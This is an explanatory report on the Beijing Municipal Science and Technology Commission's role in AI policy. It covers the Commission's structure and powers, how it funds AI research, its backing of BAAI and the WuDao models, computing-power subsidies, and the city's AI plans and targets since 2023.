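# The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and its role in AI policy

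## What the Commission is and what it can decide

The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission (北京市科学技术委员会) is the city government's science and technology department. It shares one office with the Zhongguancun Administrative Committee, the city's agency for the Zhongguancun Science Park, a technology zone with a site in each of Beijing's 16 districts. Officials usually name the two bodies together, and "the Commission" is short for both. The Commission funds AI research in Beijing, drafts or co-issues many of the city's AI plans, and helped found the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute that opened in November 2018. The city had more than 2,500 core AI companies in 2025, according to the Commission's own count, which Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) printed in *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026).

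Much of the city's AI policy concerns large models, which are AI models trained with very large amounts of data and computing power, such as those behind chatbots. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), as Beijing Daily (北京日报) reported in *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026).

The meaning of the policy term 通用人工智能, "general AI", is less clear. Translators also render it as "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine that can match people at almost any intellectual task, or "general-purpose AI", which fits an ordinary chatbot, so the choice changes how ambitious a document sounds. In April 2023 the Commission published a draft AI plan for comment, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）（征求意见稿）*, which aimed for an early form of general AI to appear by 2025. The next sentence of the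 draft is about large models for language and vision, so the term there probably includes what such models were already becoming.

### One office, two bodies in law

The Commission is still legally two bodies, the science commission proper and the Zhongguancun Administrative Committee. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission and Zhongguancun Science Park Administrative Committee* describes the science commission as a "constituent entity" of the city government, meaning one of its regular departments. The Administrative Committee is a dispatched agency, which acts for a Chinese government in a particular area or field. The science commission also has a second official name, the Beijing Municipal Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs, because recruiting overseas researchers is one of its jobs.

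Both halves rank at bureau level. In Chinese administration, a body cannot ordinarily give orders to another of the same rank. Beijing has the standing of a province, so its other municipal departments and its district governments are also at bureau level. The Commission therefore cannot simply instruct the economy bureau or Haidian District, and needs their agreement or the backing of someone more senior.

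The merger dates from 2021. At the end of 2020, the Zhongguancun Administrative Committee still had 15 offices and 93 headquarters officials, and it described itself as a standalone body in its accounts for that year, *中关村科技园区管理委员会2020年度市级部门决算信息*. Separate accounts are weak evidence of independence by themselves, because the Committee still publishes them. Its accounts for 2025, *2025年度部门决算（公开）*, came out in August 2026. Two other documents are better evidence. In a list of policy documents that the Commission's general office (2026) issued on 1 September 2026, the two bodies publish under separate names up to 2020 and jointly from 2021. In their joint report on open government for 2021, *北京市科学技术委员会、中关村科技园区管理委员会2021年政府信息公开工作年度报告*, they state that they share an office and acknowledge that they still have to combine their web pages for government information.

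The Commission and the Committee share management and staff work but keep separate accounts, and each headquarters is one of the Commission's 19 budget units. The arrangement also lets the Committee keep its powers over the science park, which an ordinary science department would lack.

### Duties and powers

The Commission's 2026 budget document, *北京市科学技术委员会2026年度部门预算信息公开*, begins by listing the Commission's duties under 21 headings, and artificial intelligence appears in none of them. All of the Commission's AI work rests on its general powers over science, research money and the park.

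The Commission drafts Beijing's local regulations and government rules on science and technology. The municipal people's congress and its standing committee adopt the regulations, and the city government adopts the rules. The Commission can also issue, in its own name, what Chinese law calls normative documents, which rank below regulations and rules and typically set out how a programme works or who qualifies for support. In 2022, for instance, the Commission and the city's finance bureau issued a pilot scheme for lump-sum research grants, which give researchers more freedom to decide how they spend the money.

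According to its report for 2021, the Commission issued eight normative documents that year, which brought the number in force to 97. It also granted 91 licences and imposed one penalty. These numbers cover every field of science and predate the chatbot boom, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. Still, the Commission evidently relies far more on money and conditions than on punishment. Nothing in its list of duties lets it license an AI model. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, oversees the registration that public chatbots need.

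The Commission has the most discretion in running science programmes. Its staff analyse which technologies the city needs and propose major research tasks. It then coordinates the programmes and funds that pay for them, including Beijing's natural science fund, and sets the rules for managing projects. It can therefore choose, without passing a regulation, which problems publicly funded AI researchers in Beijing compete to work on.

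It also sets up, manages and serves the city's new-type research institutes (新型研发机构). A new-type research institute is a publicly backed institute that sets its own research tasks and spends its funds more freely than a university or state institute. BAAI is the usual example. Qianxian Media (前线融媒), in *活力中国调研行｜北京全力打造全球人工智能创新高地* (2026), names three more in AI:

- the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence;
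- the AI for Science Institute, which the mathematician E Weinan led in founding in 2021;
- the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2024.

There is some tension in this duty, since the Commission manages institutes whose whole point is that officials should manage them less.

The Commission is also the secretariat of the dedicated office that coordinates Beijing's national assignment to become an "international science and technology innovation centre". It draws up the work programmes and annual plans and then checks that they go ahead. This role looks clerical but probably matters more than it appears, because other departments, which the Commission cannot command, answer to a plan it wrote.

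The Commission has firmer authority over the science park than over the city's other departments or the districts. It only "liaises" with the departments and "guides" the districts' work on science, but it has unified management of the 16 parks' space plans, industrial positioning and standards for admitting projects. It also appraises each park's performance. In September 2026 the city published a plan for the parks up to 2030, which Beijing Daily summarised in *海淀AI高地、朝阳AIGC集群、昌平生命谷……中关村亮出世界领先科技园区建设路线图* (2026). The plan calls for the Haidian park to become a global centre of the AI industry and the Chaoyang park a cluster for AI-generated content. It also provides for rewards and constraints on parks, and weaker city-level high-tech zones may lose their place.

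A subordinate institution, the Beijing Information Science and Technology Development Center (北京信息科技发展中心), handles the Commission's day-to-day work on AI. According to the Commission's undated guide to its institutions, *市科委、中关村管委会所属事业单位简介*, the centre's staff study trends in AI, chips and communications, keep in touch with laboratories and companies, turn what they learn into research projects, and manage those projects. A different institution, the science and technology evaluation centre, handles the review of projects before approval, so the people who shape a project do not also run its review.

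Deputies often speak for the Commission in public. Li Zhilei, a deputy director, presented its priorities for 2026 on 17 March, including a global hub for AI innovation, according to a newsflash headed *Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission* (2026). Another deputy director, Zhai Tianrui, took part in a discussion on science and industry that the state news agency Xinhua published on 1 April, *向新而行 双向奔赴 聚力向远* (2026). Sometimes a more junior official speaks about AI. *活力中国调研行丨北京AI产业何以竞逐世界赛场* (Sun, Xia and Hua, 2026) quotes Wu Jun, deputy director of the Commission's "information centre", on the city's plan for AI in scientific research. The centre is most likely the Information Science and Technology Development Center under a shorter name.

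### Who else makes AI policy in Beijing

The city government directly oversees the Commission and takes the larger decisions. The AI plan for 2023–2025 followed the usual order: the Commission published the draft in April 2023, and the city government issued the final plan in its own name that May. The mayor can also direct several departments at once, which the Commission cannot. In July 2026, Mayor Yin Yong visited the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence and its sister college and told the city's departments and Haidian District to supply them with more computing power, data and space, as Qianlong (千龙网) reported in *殷勇在北京中关村学院与中关村人工智能研究院调研时强调 聚焦人工智能赋能科学研究 打造全球人工智能创新策源地* (2026).

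The municipal Party committee ranks higher still. The Commission's listed duties include carrying out the Party committee's requirements and upholding the Party's "centralised and unified leadership" over science and technology. The Party committee has a leading group on education, science and talent, a standing panel of senior officials through which it can settle questions that span those fields. AI raises many such questions, since a new institute needs professors and students as well as a research grant.

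The municipal development and reform commission is the city's economic planning department. It prepares the five-year plans, so it has a large influence on how much of the economy AI is supposed to reach. The outline for 2026–2030 calls for making AI a new industrial cluster worth a trillion yuan, as Beijing Youth Daily reported, and for a citywide "AI+" campaign to spread the technology through other industries.

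The last of the 21 headings sets out the division of work between the Commission and the economy and information technology bureau. The Commission helps companies with research and technical innovation, and leads on moving results out of the laboratory. The bureau is responsible for where the city's industry goes, what resources it gets, how its products find buyers and how companies grow. This division is workable for a drug or a new material, where years may pass between discovery and sale, but it is much less clear for a company that trains a large model, because the same engineers may do the research and ship the product in the same month. Other headings make it less clear still, because they also give the Commission the tasks of planning the "industrialisation" of high technology and cultivating future industries.

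Joint documents are one way around the problem. Science and Technology Daily, in *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025), reported that the Commission issued the plan for AI in scientific research with other municipal bodies. A joint document commits each signatory to its share of the work, but it can leave outsiders unsure who is responsible if a target is missed.

An AI task force (人工智能专班) also brings together members from several departments. In its draft of April 2023, the Commission proposed strengthening this existing group. The vice mayor in charge of science would head it, and each member would have a defined share of the work. The Commission is secretariat for the office that builds the innovation centre, and that office would handle coordination with national ministries. Under this plan, the vice mayor would supply the authority that the Commission lacks over departments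 of equal rank, and the Commission would keep its influence over the agenda. The draft shows what the Commission wanted, but it is weaker evidence of how the task force works today. China Daily reported that Jin Wei, a vice mayor, presented the city's science spending at a news conference in March 2026, but this does not establish who heads the task force now.

The districts control much of what an AI company needs locally, including premises. In the draft, the Commission assigned them specific tasks. Haidian and Chaoyang would each host a public computing centre. Haidian would also build the next version of its "city brain", a system for managing traffic and public safety, and the economic development zone in the city's south-east would extend its trial area for self-driving cars. Each district was also to build up AI clusters according to its strengths. City and district officials would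 jointly support promising companies, and each company would have a named official to help with its problems.

### The other Zhongguancun committee

The Administrative Committee of Zhongguancun Science City (中关村科学城管委会), another body in Haidian, is easy to confuse with the Commission. It has almost the same English name as the Zhongguancun Administrative Committee, works in the same industry and gives out its own AI subsidies. The Zhongguancun Administrative Committee covers all 16 parks across Beijing. Zhongguancun Science City, formerly the Zhongguancun Haidian Science Park, has a core of 174 square kilometres and extends to the whole of Haidian and part of neighbouring Changping, according to the International Association of Science Parks (IASP) in *Administrative Committee of Zhongguancun Science City*.

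Tang Chao is a deputy director of the Science City committee and a deputy head of Haidian District, according to Beijing Daily's *北京首批科学智能标杆案例亮相* (2026). The committee also has its own AI policy. In August 2024, Zhongguancun Science City published an action plan for putting AI to use across the area in 2024–2026. In November 2026 it presented 67 model cases from that effort, in fields from battery materials to disaster warning, according to Beijing Daily's *人工智能赋能城市从“被展示”迈向“被使用” 中关村人工智能与未来城市论坛举行* (2026). English-language coverage often shortens both bodies' names to "Zhongguancun", so a subsidy or target under that label may be Haidian's rather than the Commission's.

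## How the Commission pays for AI research, and its backing of BAAI

In 2025 the two halves of the Commission together spent about 12.9 billion yuan (roughly $1.8 billion) on every field of science and on the parks.

| Billion yuan | Planned for 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science commission | 9.50 | 11.10 | 10.34 |
| Zhongguancun Administrative Committee | 1.87 | 1.85 | 1.86 |

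These figures come from the 2026 budgets and 2025 accounts of the science commission and the Administrative Committee. The two bodies' totals almost certainly don't overlap, even though both list the same subordinate units. In 2025 the Administrative Committee spent 1.80 billion yuan under the heading "other science and technology", while the science commission spent only 0.30 billion, so the science commission's account cannot include the Administrative Committee's.

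The science commission's 2026 budget of 10.34 billion yuan is 8.9% above its opening budget for 2025, but below what it spent that year. Spending on applied research, for instance, was 27% over plan in 2025, so total spending in 2026 may well exceed the budget too. The commission spent 5.26 billion yuan in 2020, according to its accounts for that year, and its spending on basic research has risen since 2020 from 1.96 billion to 5.27 billion.

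The amount of this that goes to AI is much harder to find. The accounts list spending by type of research (basic research, applied research at 3.03 billion yuan, technology development at 0.66 billion), not by field. The explanations accompanying the budgets and accounts have no line for AI, for new-type research institutes as a group, or for BAAI. The science commission lists more support for new-type institutes among its reasons for the 2026 increase, but gives no amount.

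The Commission also distributes only part of the city's science money. The municipal government spent 45.05 billion yuan on science and technology in 2025 and plans to spend 47.96 billion in 2026, according to the city finance bureau (北京市财政局) in *关于北京市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算的报告* (2026). The Commission's two halves accounted for about a quarter of the 2025 total. The bureau names new-type institutes as a priority in both years but again gives no figure for them. BAAI could therefore be receiving city money from other departments, and its total public funding is unknown.

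Some smaller funding channels are more transparent. The Administrative Committee has set aside 450 million yuan in 2026 for high-tech companies of all kinds. A company gets up to 100,000 yuan when it first qualifies as a "national high-tech enterprise" and up to 50,000 when it renews the status. It can get another 100,000 when it outgrows the small-business category. An AI start-up can receive this money, but it would buy very little computing power.

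The Beijing Natural Science Foundation, which the Commission manages, pays for more basic work. AI is a priority field in the foundation's August 2026 call, which includes funds run jointly with districts and a drug company. Grants from these joint funds range from 300,000 to 3 million yuan. The foundation also issued a 2026 guide for research that combines AI with other sciences. Under one topic, mathematicians would develop AI methods that solve differential equations and give results other people can check and interpret. Under another, physicists would build a database on how materials conduct electricity in a magnetic field and use machine learning to look for patterns in it. Much of this money goes to scientists who use AI rather than develop it.

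### One grant from call to award

The Commission awards project grants under rules that it revised in March 2023. Its explanation of the revision lists four ways to choose a research team:

- open competition;
- direct assignment to a chosen institution;
- an open challenge (揭榜挂帅), in which the Commission publishes a problem with targets and invites teams to take it on;
- a "horse race" (赛马制), in which several teams work on the same problem in parallel.

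On 13 November 2026 the Commission published a list of ten AI application projects it proposed to fund. The ninth, an AI system for managing research calls, would automate part of the process described here.

For one of five challenges in a September 2026 call, *2026年度“AI+”方向“揭榜挂帅”专项榜单及AI赋能生物育种征集方向*, the Commission wanted software that would help officials draft calls, answer applicants' questions, pick expert reviewers and suggest scores. Each challenge offered up to 5 million yuan and had to be finished within a year. The developer must train a specialised model on top of a Chinese one, make it run on at least two kinds of Chinese chip, and give it at least 20 years of project records. The system must score the numerical parts of applications correctly at least 95% of the time and detect reviewers' conflicts of interest.

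After teams apply, the Commission checks their paperwork and makes an administrative decision. Experts then examine the research plan and the budget together. For competitive projects, the Commission must publish its proposed awards for five working days, during which anyone can object. In this case the period ran from 13 to 19 November, and the proposed recipient was a Beijing company, Zhongke Wenge (中科闻歌). Objections had to be in writing, with a real name or, for organisations, an official seal. The list does not include the award amounts.

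Once an award is final, the recipient signs a contract that sets out the work, and the Commission publishes the result unless it is secret. A final evaluation covers both the science and the spending. For the call-management system, outside testers will check at least 100 items against each numerical target. The 2023 rules save time but loosen oversight by letting a recipient with a clean record over the previous three years ask to assemble its own evaluation panel and then file the verdict with the Commission.

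Two more of the September challenges reached the November list: a security gate that finds phones and smart glasses on people entering exam halls, and a set of AI agents for personnel management. The list did not include the remaining two, a model for detecting attacks on video camera networks and a speech-writing assistant that draws on official archives. The Commission gave no reason. The list also has two projects on AI for breeding livestock and wheat, which the same call had invited.

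The other five projects concern weather and climate. Three teams, one of them from China Telecom, are to work on forecasting extreme weather up to six hours ahead, at a resolution of 100 metres within Beijing's Sixth Ring Road. They have to install their models at the city's weather observatory by the end of May 2027, and will then run them through the flood season. The task comes from an August call, *2026年度AI+气象“揭榜挂帅”专项榜单*. The Commission labelled this an open challenge, but it looks a lot like a horse race because three teams have the same task.

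The Commission did not say how many teams applied, and an older programme gives only a rough idea of the odds of being funded. In 2020 the Commission collected 34 proposals for turning research into products at Huairou Science City, a research district north-east of central Beijing, and funded 22 of them. It provided 84.9 million yuan, and the recipients were to add 182.6 million of their own. That programme predates the current rules and had little to do with AI.

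The five September challenges would cost at most 25 million yuan in total, about 0.25% of the science commission's 2026 budget. Grants like these suit tasks that officials can specify in advance and test a year later. They are much less suited to developing a new kind of model, for which the city had already chosen a different arrangement.

### BAAI and the WuDao project

The Commission and Haidian District launched BAAI in November 2018, according to Beijing Daily. They wanted it to support scientists working on the most basic problems in AI. The national science ministry also supported its founding, Jiang (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*.

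As a new-type institute, BAAI had more freedom over its work and money than an ordinary grant recipient, and it could bring in part-time staff from other institutions. Three years after its launch, it had more than 260 people, including 94 part-time "BAAI scholars" and more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers. By then it had helped publish over 1,470 papers. Its stated goal was to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within ten years of its founding.

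In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, BAAI brought together about 100 researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies to build very large models that could handle Chinese and English, and images as well as text. The project was called WuDao (悟道), roughly "awakening to the Way", and its organisers decided from the start to release the results openly. BAAI's chairman, the Peking University professor Huang Tiejun, told Beijing Daily in July 2026 that city officials had approved extra money for BAAI to buy computing power for the project. The newspaper did not give the amount or name the officials, so it is unclear what part the Commission played.

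BAAI released WuDao 2.0 in 2021, eight months after the project began. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model from the year before. But WuDao 2.0 was a "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters, whereas GPT-3 used all of its parameters every time. The tenfold difference in size therefore did not mean a tenfold difference in computing or ability. WuDao 2.0 was still a very large engineering project for a three-year-old institute, and few groups had trained a model on that scale.

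Several people who led WuDao or did its core research now run companies. Tang Jie founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. Beijing Daily also names Liu Zhiyuan and Zeng Guoyang, who went on to ModelBest (面壁智能), and Qi Fanchao of DeepLang (深言科技). *Huang Tiejun* (Peking University Brain-inspired Lab, 2025) summarises an interview in which Huang called incubating companies a by-product of BAAI's work and described its job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do".

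### How much credit the city can take

Beijing Daily says the city produced a generation of model companies by creating a freer kind of institute and paying for computing at the right moment. Huang told the newspaper that the decision to fund computing was extremely valuable for China's chance to catch the large-model boom. Both have an interest in crediting the city, since Huang chairs the institute that got the money and Beijing Daily is the newspaper of the city's Party committee.

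Parts of this account are well supported. Jiang, writing for a Hong Kong newspaper, also found that a number of WuDao researchers were leading prominent AI start-ups. The timing fits too, since the money came before there was an obvious commercial reason to train such models. University groups rarely had enough computing power to train them alone, and any one group would have struggled to assemble 100 people from ten institutions.

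The claim that the companies exist because of the city's money is much weaker. Zhipu was founded in 2019, a year before the WuDao project started, although Beijing Daily places it among the companies that followed. Moonshot was founded later, in 2023, but by then ChatGPT had shown investors everywhere what large models could do. Many of the researchers already had posts at leading universities and would probably have worked on language models anyway. In Hangzhou, DeepSeek and Alibaba built some of China's strongest models without support from an institute like BAAI. When asked why the breakthroughs happened in Beijing, Huang himself began with the city's talent.

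The city's money probably gave a group of able researchers experience with very large models a year or two earlier than they would otherwise have had it, which may have been a valuable head start. A stronger claim would require knowing the size of the computing grant and what other resources BAAI could have drawn on.

### BAAI since 2025, and the US Entity List

BAAI kept releasing models, datasets and tools after WuDao. By its own count, reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), it had published about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets by March 2025, and the models had been downloaded more than 600 million times. Nine months earlier, Jiang had put the downloads of its open-source language models at 47 million. The two numbers probably cover different sets of models, and software can download the same model repeatedly, so neither is a good measure of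 how many people use BAAI's work.

BAAI's research has also moved some way from chatbots. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) singles out Emu, a family of models that handle text, images and video together, from the work of the city's new AI institutes. In 2026 the Beijing models that drew most attention came from companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu. BAAI's shift fits Huang's description of its job, since companies are no longer reluctant to train large language models.

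On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization". It also said the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The bureau accused them jointly, so it is unclear which of them allegedly worked on the chips, and it published no evidence with the notice. A committee of US departments decides on listings by majority vote. The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe", which is well short of proof in court.

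Exporters now need a licence to send BAAI anything that US export rules cover, and officials will refuse applications by default. The restriction extends to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, including most of the advanced chips used in AI. BAAI can therefore no longer count on buying the best processors, however much money the city gives it. Zhipu already faced the same restrictions. Federal Register (2025) records that the department had listed it and several related companies in January.

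BAAI condemned the decision and asked the US government to reverse it. In the statement Cheng reported, it said its research was open to the public and that it had taken part in international discussions on AI safety. This openness counts in BAAI's favour, since published models are not reserved for the Chinese army. It does not settle the matter, because the army can download them too and BAAI could have done other work that it did not publish.

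### The other institutes and the key laboratories

By June 2025 the city had set up four new AI research institutions, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. These were most likely BAAI, which came first, and the three other new-type institutes in AI. At the end of 2025 Beijing had ten new-type institutes across AI and other frontier fields, such as quantum information and brain science, according to the city statistics bureau.

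The city says it wants these institutes to follow different technical routes, and to some extent they do. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, under the computer scientist Zhu Songchun, has looked for alternatives to ever larger language models, while the AI for Science Institute applies AI to research in other fields. Supporting different approaches is a sensible hedge for a public funder, because companies have strong reasons to concentrate on whatever is currently working.

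The institutes can also take part in ordinary project grants. On the November 2026 list, the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence is a partner in the livestock-breeding project. Its sister college, Zhongguancun Academy, is to work with Tsinghua University to develop a system for forecasting extreme rainfall. A new-type institute may therefore be free to manage its own budget and still do work that the Commission has specified in detail.

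The city has also named a first group of 23 municipal key laboratories in AI, in areas such as large models and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other physical machines. A key laboratory in China is usually a team inside an existing university, institute or company that the government has recognised and agreed to support, which is a smaller commitment than creating a new institute. The municipal government's account does not give the laboratories' names or budgets. Beijing also has 21 national key laboratories in AI, which answer to the central government's science system, and much of the AI research in the capital does not depend on the Commission.

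## The plans for large models since 2023 and their results

The Commission published a draft of Beijing's main AI plan for 2023–2025 on its website in April 2023, and the city government issued the final version on 30 May. In the draft, the Commission set out to fix four problems: too little original research, foreign control of some key technologies, a shortage of top researchers, and fragmented commercial use.

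The targets for 2025 were for the core AI industry to reach 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) and keep growing by more than 10% a year, and for the wider industries it influences to pass a trillion yuan. The city was to gain 5 to 10 new "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) and have more than 10,000 senior AI scholars. The Commission also wanted the city to be largely self-sufficient in computing chips by then.

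### From the draft to the final plan

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), an English summary of the final plan, lists the same 16 tasks in the same order as the draft. The final plan also kept the 300 billion yuan target and the 10% growth rate, as Global Times reported in *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023).

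The wording may have become slightly more cautious. In the draft, Beijing was to become a globally influential centre of AI innovation by 2025. According to a second English summary from the Beijing Municipal Government, the centre will have "basically taken shape" by then.

The two English summaries differ more on foreign technology. One goal of the draft is "domestic substitution" (国产替代), which the second summary translates as making alternatives to imported products. The first mentions only "a series of independent accomplishments", so someone who read only that summary could miss one of the plan's main aims. Chinese coverage was clearer. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) put domestic chips in its headline, *北京将推动国产人工智能芯片突破* (2023).

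Both summaries omit a lot of detail, so there may have been smaller changes. Still, the Commission's draft seems to have become city policy within two months with little change, which is good evidence of the Commission's influence over AI policy in 2023. The change of issuer probably mattered more than any change in wording, because the Commission has limited authority over other departments.

### Computing power

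The city government also published 21 measures for general AI in May 2023 to carry out the plan. The government's official English text calls the field "AGI", although the measures also cover customer service at banks. The text does not assign the measures to particular departments, but later subsidy rules show who pays for some of them.

The quickest way to get AI developers more computing power was to rent it, so cloud companies would open their capacity to them under a partnership programme. Meanwhile, the city would build the public computing centres planned for Haidian and Chaoyang, and a shared platform would manage capacity across clouds. The Commission's draft also proposed working with Hebei, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia.

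Several bodies subsidise computing power because it is expensive to rent. In February 2025, Haidian's Zhongguancun Science City committee published a draft called *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施（公开征求意见稿）*. It proposed refunding large-model companies up to 50% of their spending on Chinese computing power, capped at 20 million yuan a year each.

Under these terms, companies get no refund on spending above 40 million yuan unless officials relax the cap for a "major project". The scheme would therefore help medium-sized developers most. Below the cap, a full 50% refund would make Chinese chips worth renting even if they cost almost twice as much as foreign ones for the same work. The committee planned to spend at most 300 million yuan a year, enough to pay 15 companies the maximum refund.

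Haidian has since introduced a computing subsidy. Tang Chao, the deputy district head, confirmed this in Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026), but the article does not give the rate or the cap. The final terms may differ from the draft.

The economic development zone published a guide to the terms of its computing vouchers for the second half of 2025. The Commission launched its own vouchers for small technology companies in September 2026, as Beijing Youth Daily reported in *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026).

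| Scheme | Largest share of bill covered | Yearly cap per company (yuan) | Bill at which the cap applies (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science City committee, 2025 draft | 50%, Chinese computing only | 20 million | 40 million |
| Economic development zone, 2025 | 30% | 20 million | about 67 million |
| Commission, 2026: company in a recognised incubator | 25% | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Commission, 2026: other small companies | 25% | 200,000 | 800,000 |

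The Commission's vouchers could help a start-up adapt an existing model but would make almost no difference to a company training a large one from scratch.

The city's economy and information technology bureau supports much bigger users. Its 2025 voucher rules set a minimum of 80 million yuan of computing for companies that train large models or run platforms that let other companies use them, and 20 million for developers of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. The 2026 rules opened the vouchers to new-type research institutes, open-source projects and newly registered models without listing a minimum for them. BAAI can therefore apply for computing money from a department other than the Commission.

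In both years the bureau required applicants to rent from a supplier with no ties to them, which stopped corporate groups from billing themselves to collect the subsidy. Applicants also could not have other municipal support for the same purpose. This rule does not mention district money, so some companies may be able to combine it with the municipal subsidy.

The bureau has also tried to increase the supply of Chinese chips. In 2024 it proposed helping local companies buy them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*.

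### Data, models and first customers

For training data, the 21 measures provide for large collections of Chinese text, data trading through licensed exchanges, and a platform where specialists label data in detail. The city has since opened a data training base with a "sandbox", a controlled setting for using data from fields such as medicine and aerospace.

The Science City committee proposed paying companies that sell training data up to 30% of the sale price, capped at 3 million yuan, if an unrelated company used the data to develop a large model. This is a sensible way to check quality, since officials would otherwise have to judge the data themselves. The economy bureau offers vouchers worth up to 500,000 yuan to organisations that make a training dataset public for the first time, according to the Beijing Investment Promotion Bureau's *Invest in Beijing*.

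The measures on models cover more efficient training, tools for cleaning data, open platforms that test models automatically, and research on alternatives such as brain-inspired AI. The Science City committee's draft offered up to 30 million yuan to organisations that build shared facilities, including test platforms for models and chips.

Another measure concerns software that lets models run on different chips. This matters because Beijing is trying to replace foreign hardware, and developers are reluctant to rewrite their code for every new Chinese processor. BAAI has released FlagOS, software meant to let developers write a program once and run it on many chips, according to Beijing Youth Daily. Zhipu has adapted its models to more than 40 Chinese chips, Qianxian Media reported. Neither report gives figures for how much slower the models run on these chips.

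Six of the 21 measures aim to find early uses, and so early customers, for the technology:

- government: answering questions about policy and handling applications and complaints;
- medicine: directing patients to the right service and helping doctors with diagnosis;
- science: research on new materials and drugs;
- finance: risk control, investment advice and customer service, with projects chosen through open challenges;
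- driving: combining data from different sensors and sharing datasets from cars and roads;
- city management: using large models to develop "city brain" systems and support officials' decisions.

Some of these uses are now ordinary. Digital assistants answer questions in government service halls, and a Beijing court uses one to teach schoolchildren about the law, Beijing Daily reported in *AI之城铺展民生新画卷* (2026).

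The Science City committee also proposed subsidies for AI developers' customers. A company using a Chinese large model through a paid connection could get half the fee back, up to 5 million yuan a year. An organisation that opened its core business to AI developers could get up to half the value of the contract, capped at 10 million yuan. Subsidising customers spreads the money more widely than grants to developers, but some of it will go to companies that would have bought the service anyway.

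### The plans that followed

City bodies have issued at least seven more AI plans since 2023.

| Plan | Issuer | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ (July 2024) | Development and reform commission, economy bureau and the Commission | 3–5 foundation models, 100 excellent industry models and 1,000 success stories by the end of 2025 |
| AI and new materials (January 2025) | The Commission and economy bureau | 18 tasks for 2025–2027, including materials data and intelligent laboratories |
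| Embodied AI (2025) | City authorities | Better "brain" models for robots and a largely domestic supply chain by 2027 |
| AI for Science (July 2025) | The Commission, development and reform commission, economy bureau and Haidian District | At least 10 scientific databases and uses in at least 5 fields by 2027 |
| AI innovation action plan (January 2026) | Presented by the development and reform commission | A core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan in about two years |
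| AI for Science (mid-2026) | Municipal Party committee's leading group on education, science and talent | A global centre for AI in science by 2028, through 18 tasks |
| AI agents (July 2026) | Development and reform commission and three other departments | 10 measures, with up to 100 million yuan for selected projects |

The AI+ targets come from the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The plan's five benchmark projects were in fields such as robotics, education and healthcare. Wang (2026), in the newspaper China City News, lists more targets from the January 2026 action plan, including a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips, at least 20 new unicorns and industry investment funds of at least 200 billion yuan.

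The lead department is usually listed first in a joint Chinese document, so the order of issuers suggests who is in charge. The Commission is listed first in the 2025 plans for science and materials. The development and reform commission is listed first in AI+ and the agent measures, and its director, Yang Xiuling, presented the January 2026 plan. The Commission wrote the city's general AI plan in 2023, but it has probably since lost some of that role to the development and reform commission.

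The commission remained influential in AI for science. In January 2025 it published a draft action plan for AI-enabled scientific research in 2025–2027, *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）*. The draft called for AI to reach at least four fields of research, and the final version raised this to at least five, according to Science and Technology Daily.

A year later, the Party leading group issued the next science plan, for 2026–2028, as People's Daily Online reported in *北京市、AIによる科学研究支援の実施案を発表* (2026). The 2025 plan still had more than a year to run. The new plan puts autonomous laboratories first, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026). In these laboratories, computer models propose experiments and the results feed back into the models. The plan also covers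 recruitment and training, which may be why the leading group took it on. The change gives AI for science more political weight but makes the Commission's responsibility for the subject less visible.

The agent measures support research on models that keep learning after release and on the software that manages a model's memory and tools. They also encourage districts to hand out vouchers for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and AI companies charge for. *北京推出10条举措加快智能体引领发展* (Zhang, 2026) reported the 100 million yuan limit for selected projects.

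Liu Weihua, a deputy director of the Commission, told Science and Technology Daily that a research agent called Literature Compass writes a specialist review in three hours with 90% accuracy and has produced 40,000 of them. Liu did not explain how the accuracy was measured. If that figure means one statement in ten is wrong, a researcher would still have to check the whole review.

### Targets and results

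Beijing's core AI industry passed 450 billion yuan in 2025, according to the Commission's figures in Beijing Youth Daily. That is at least 50% above the target. The city also reports 15,000 AI scholars, but the target was for "high-level" scholars, who may not be the same group. It had about 40 AI unicorns, but this total does not show how many were new.

The growth was concentrated in Haidian, which reported more than 350 billion yuan and about 80% of the city's AI companies, according to Chen (2026) in *海淀AI产业再提速，联动发展区划定8.65平方公里“新赛道”*. District policies, or the universities and companies already there, could therefore explain much of the city's result.

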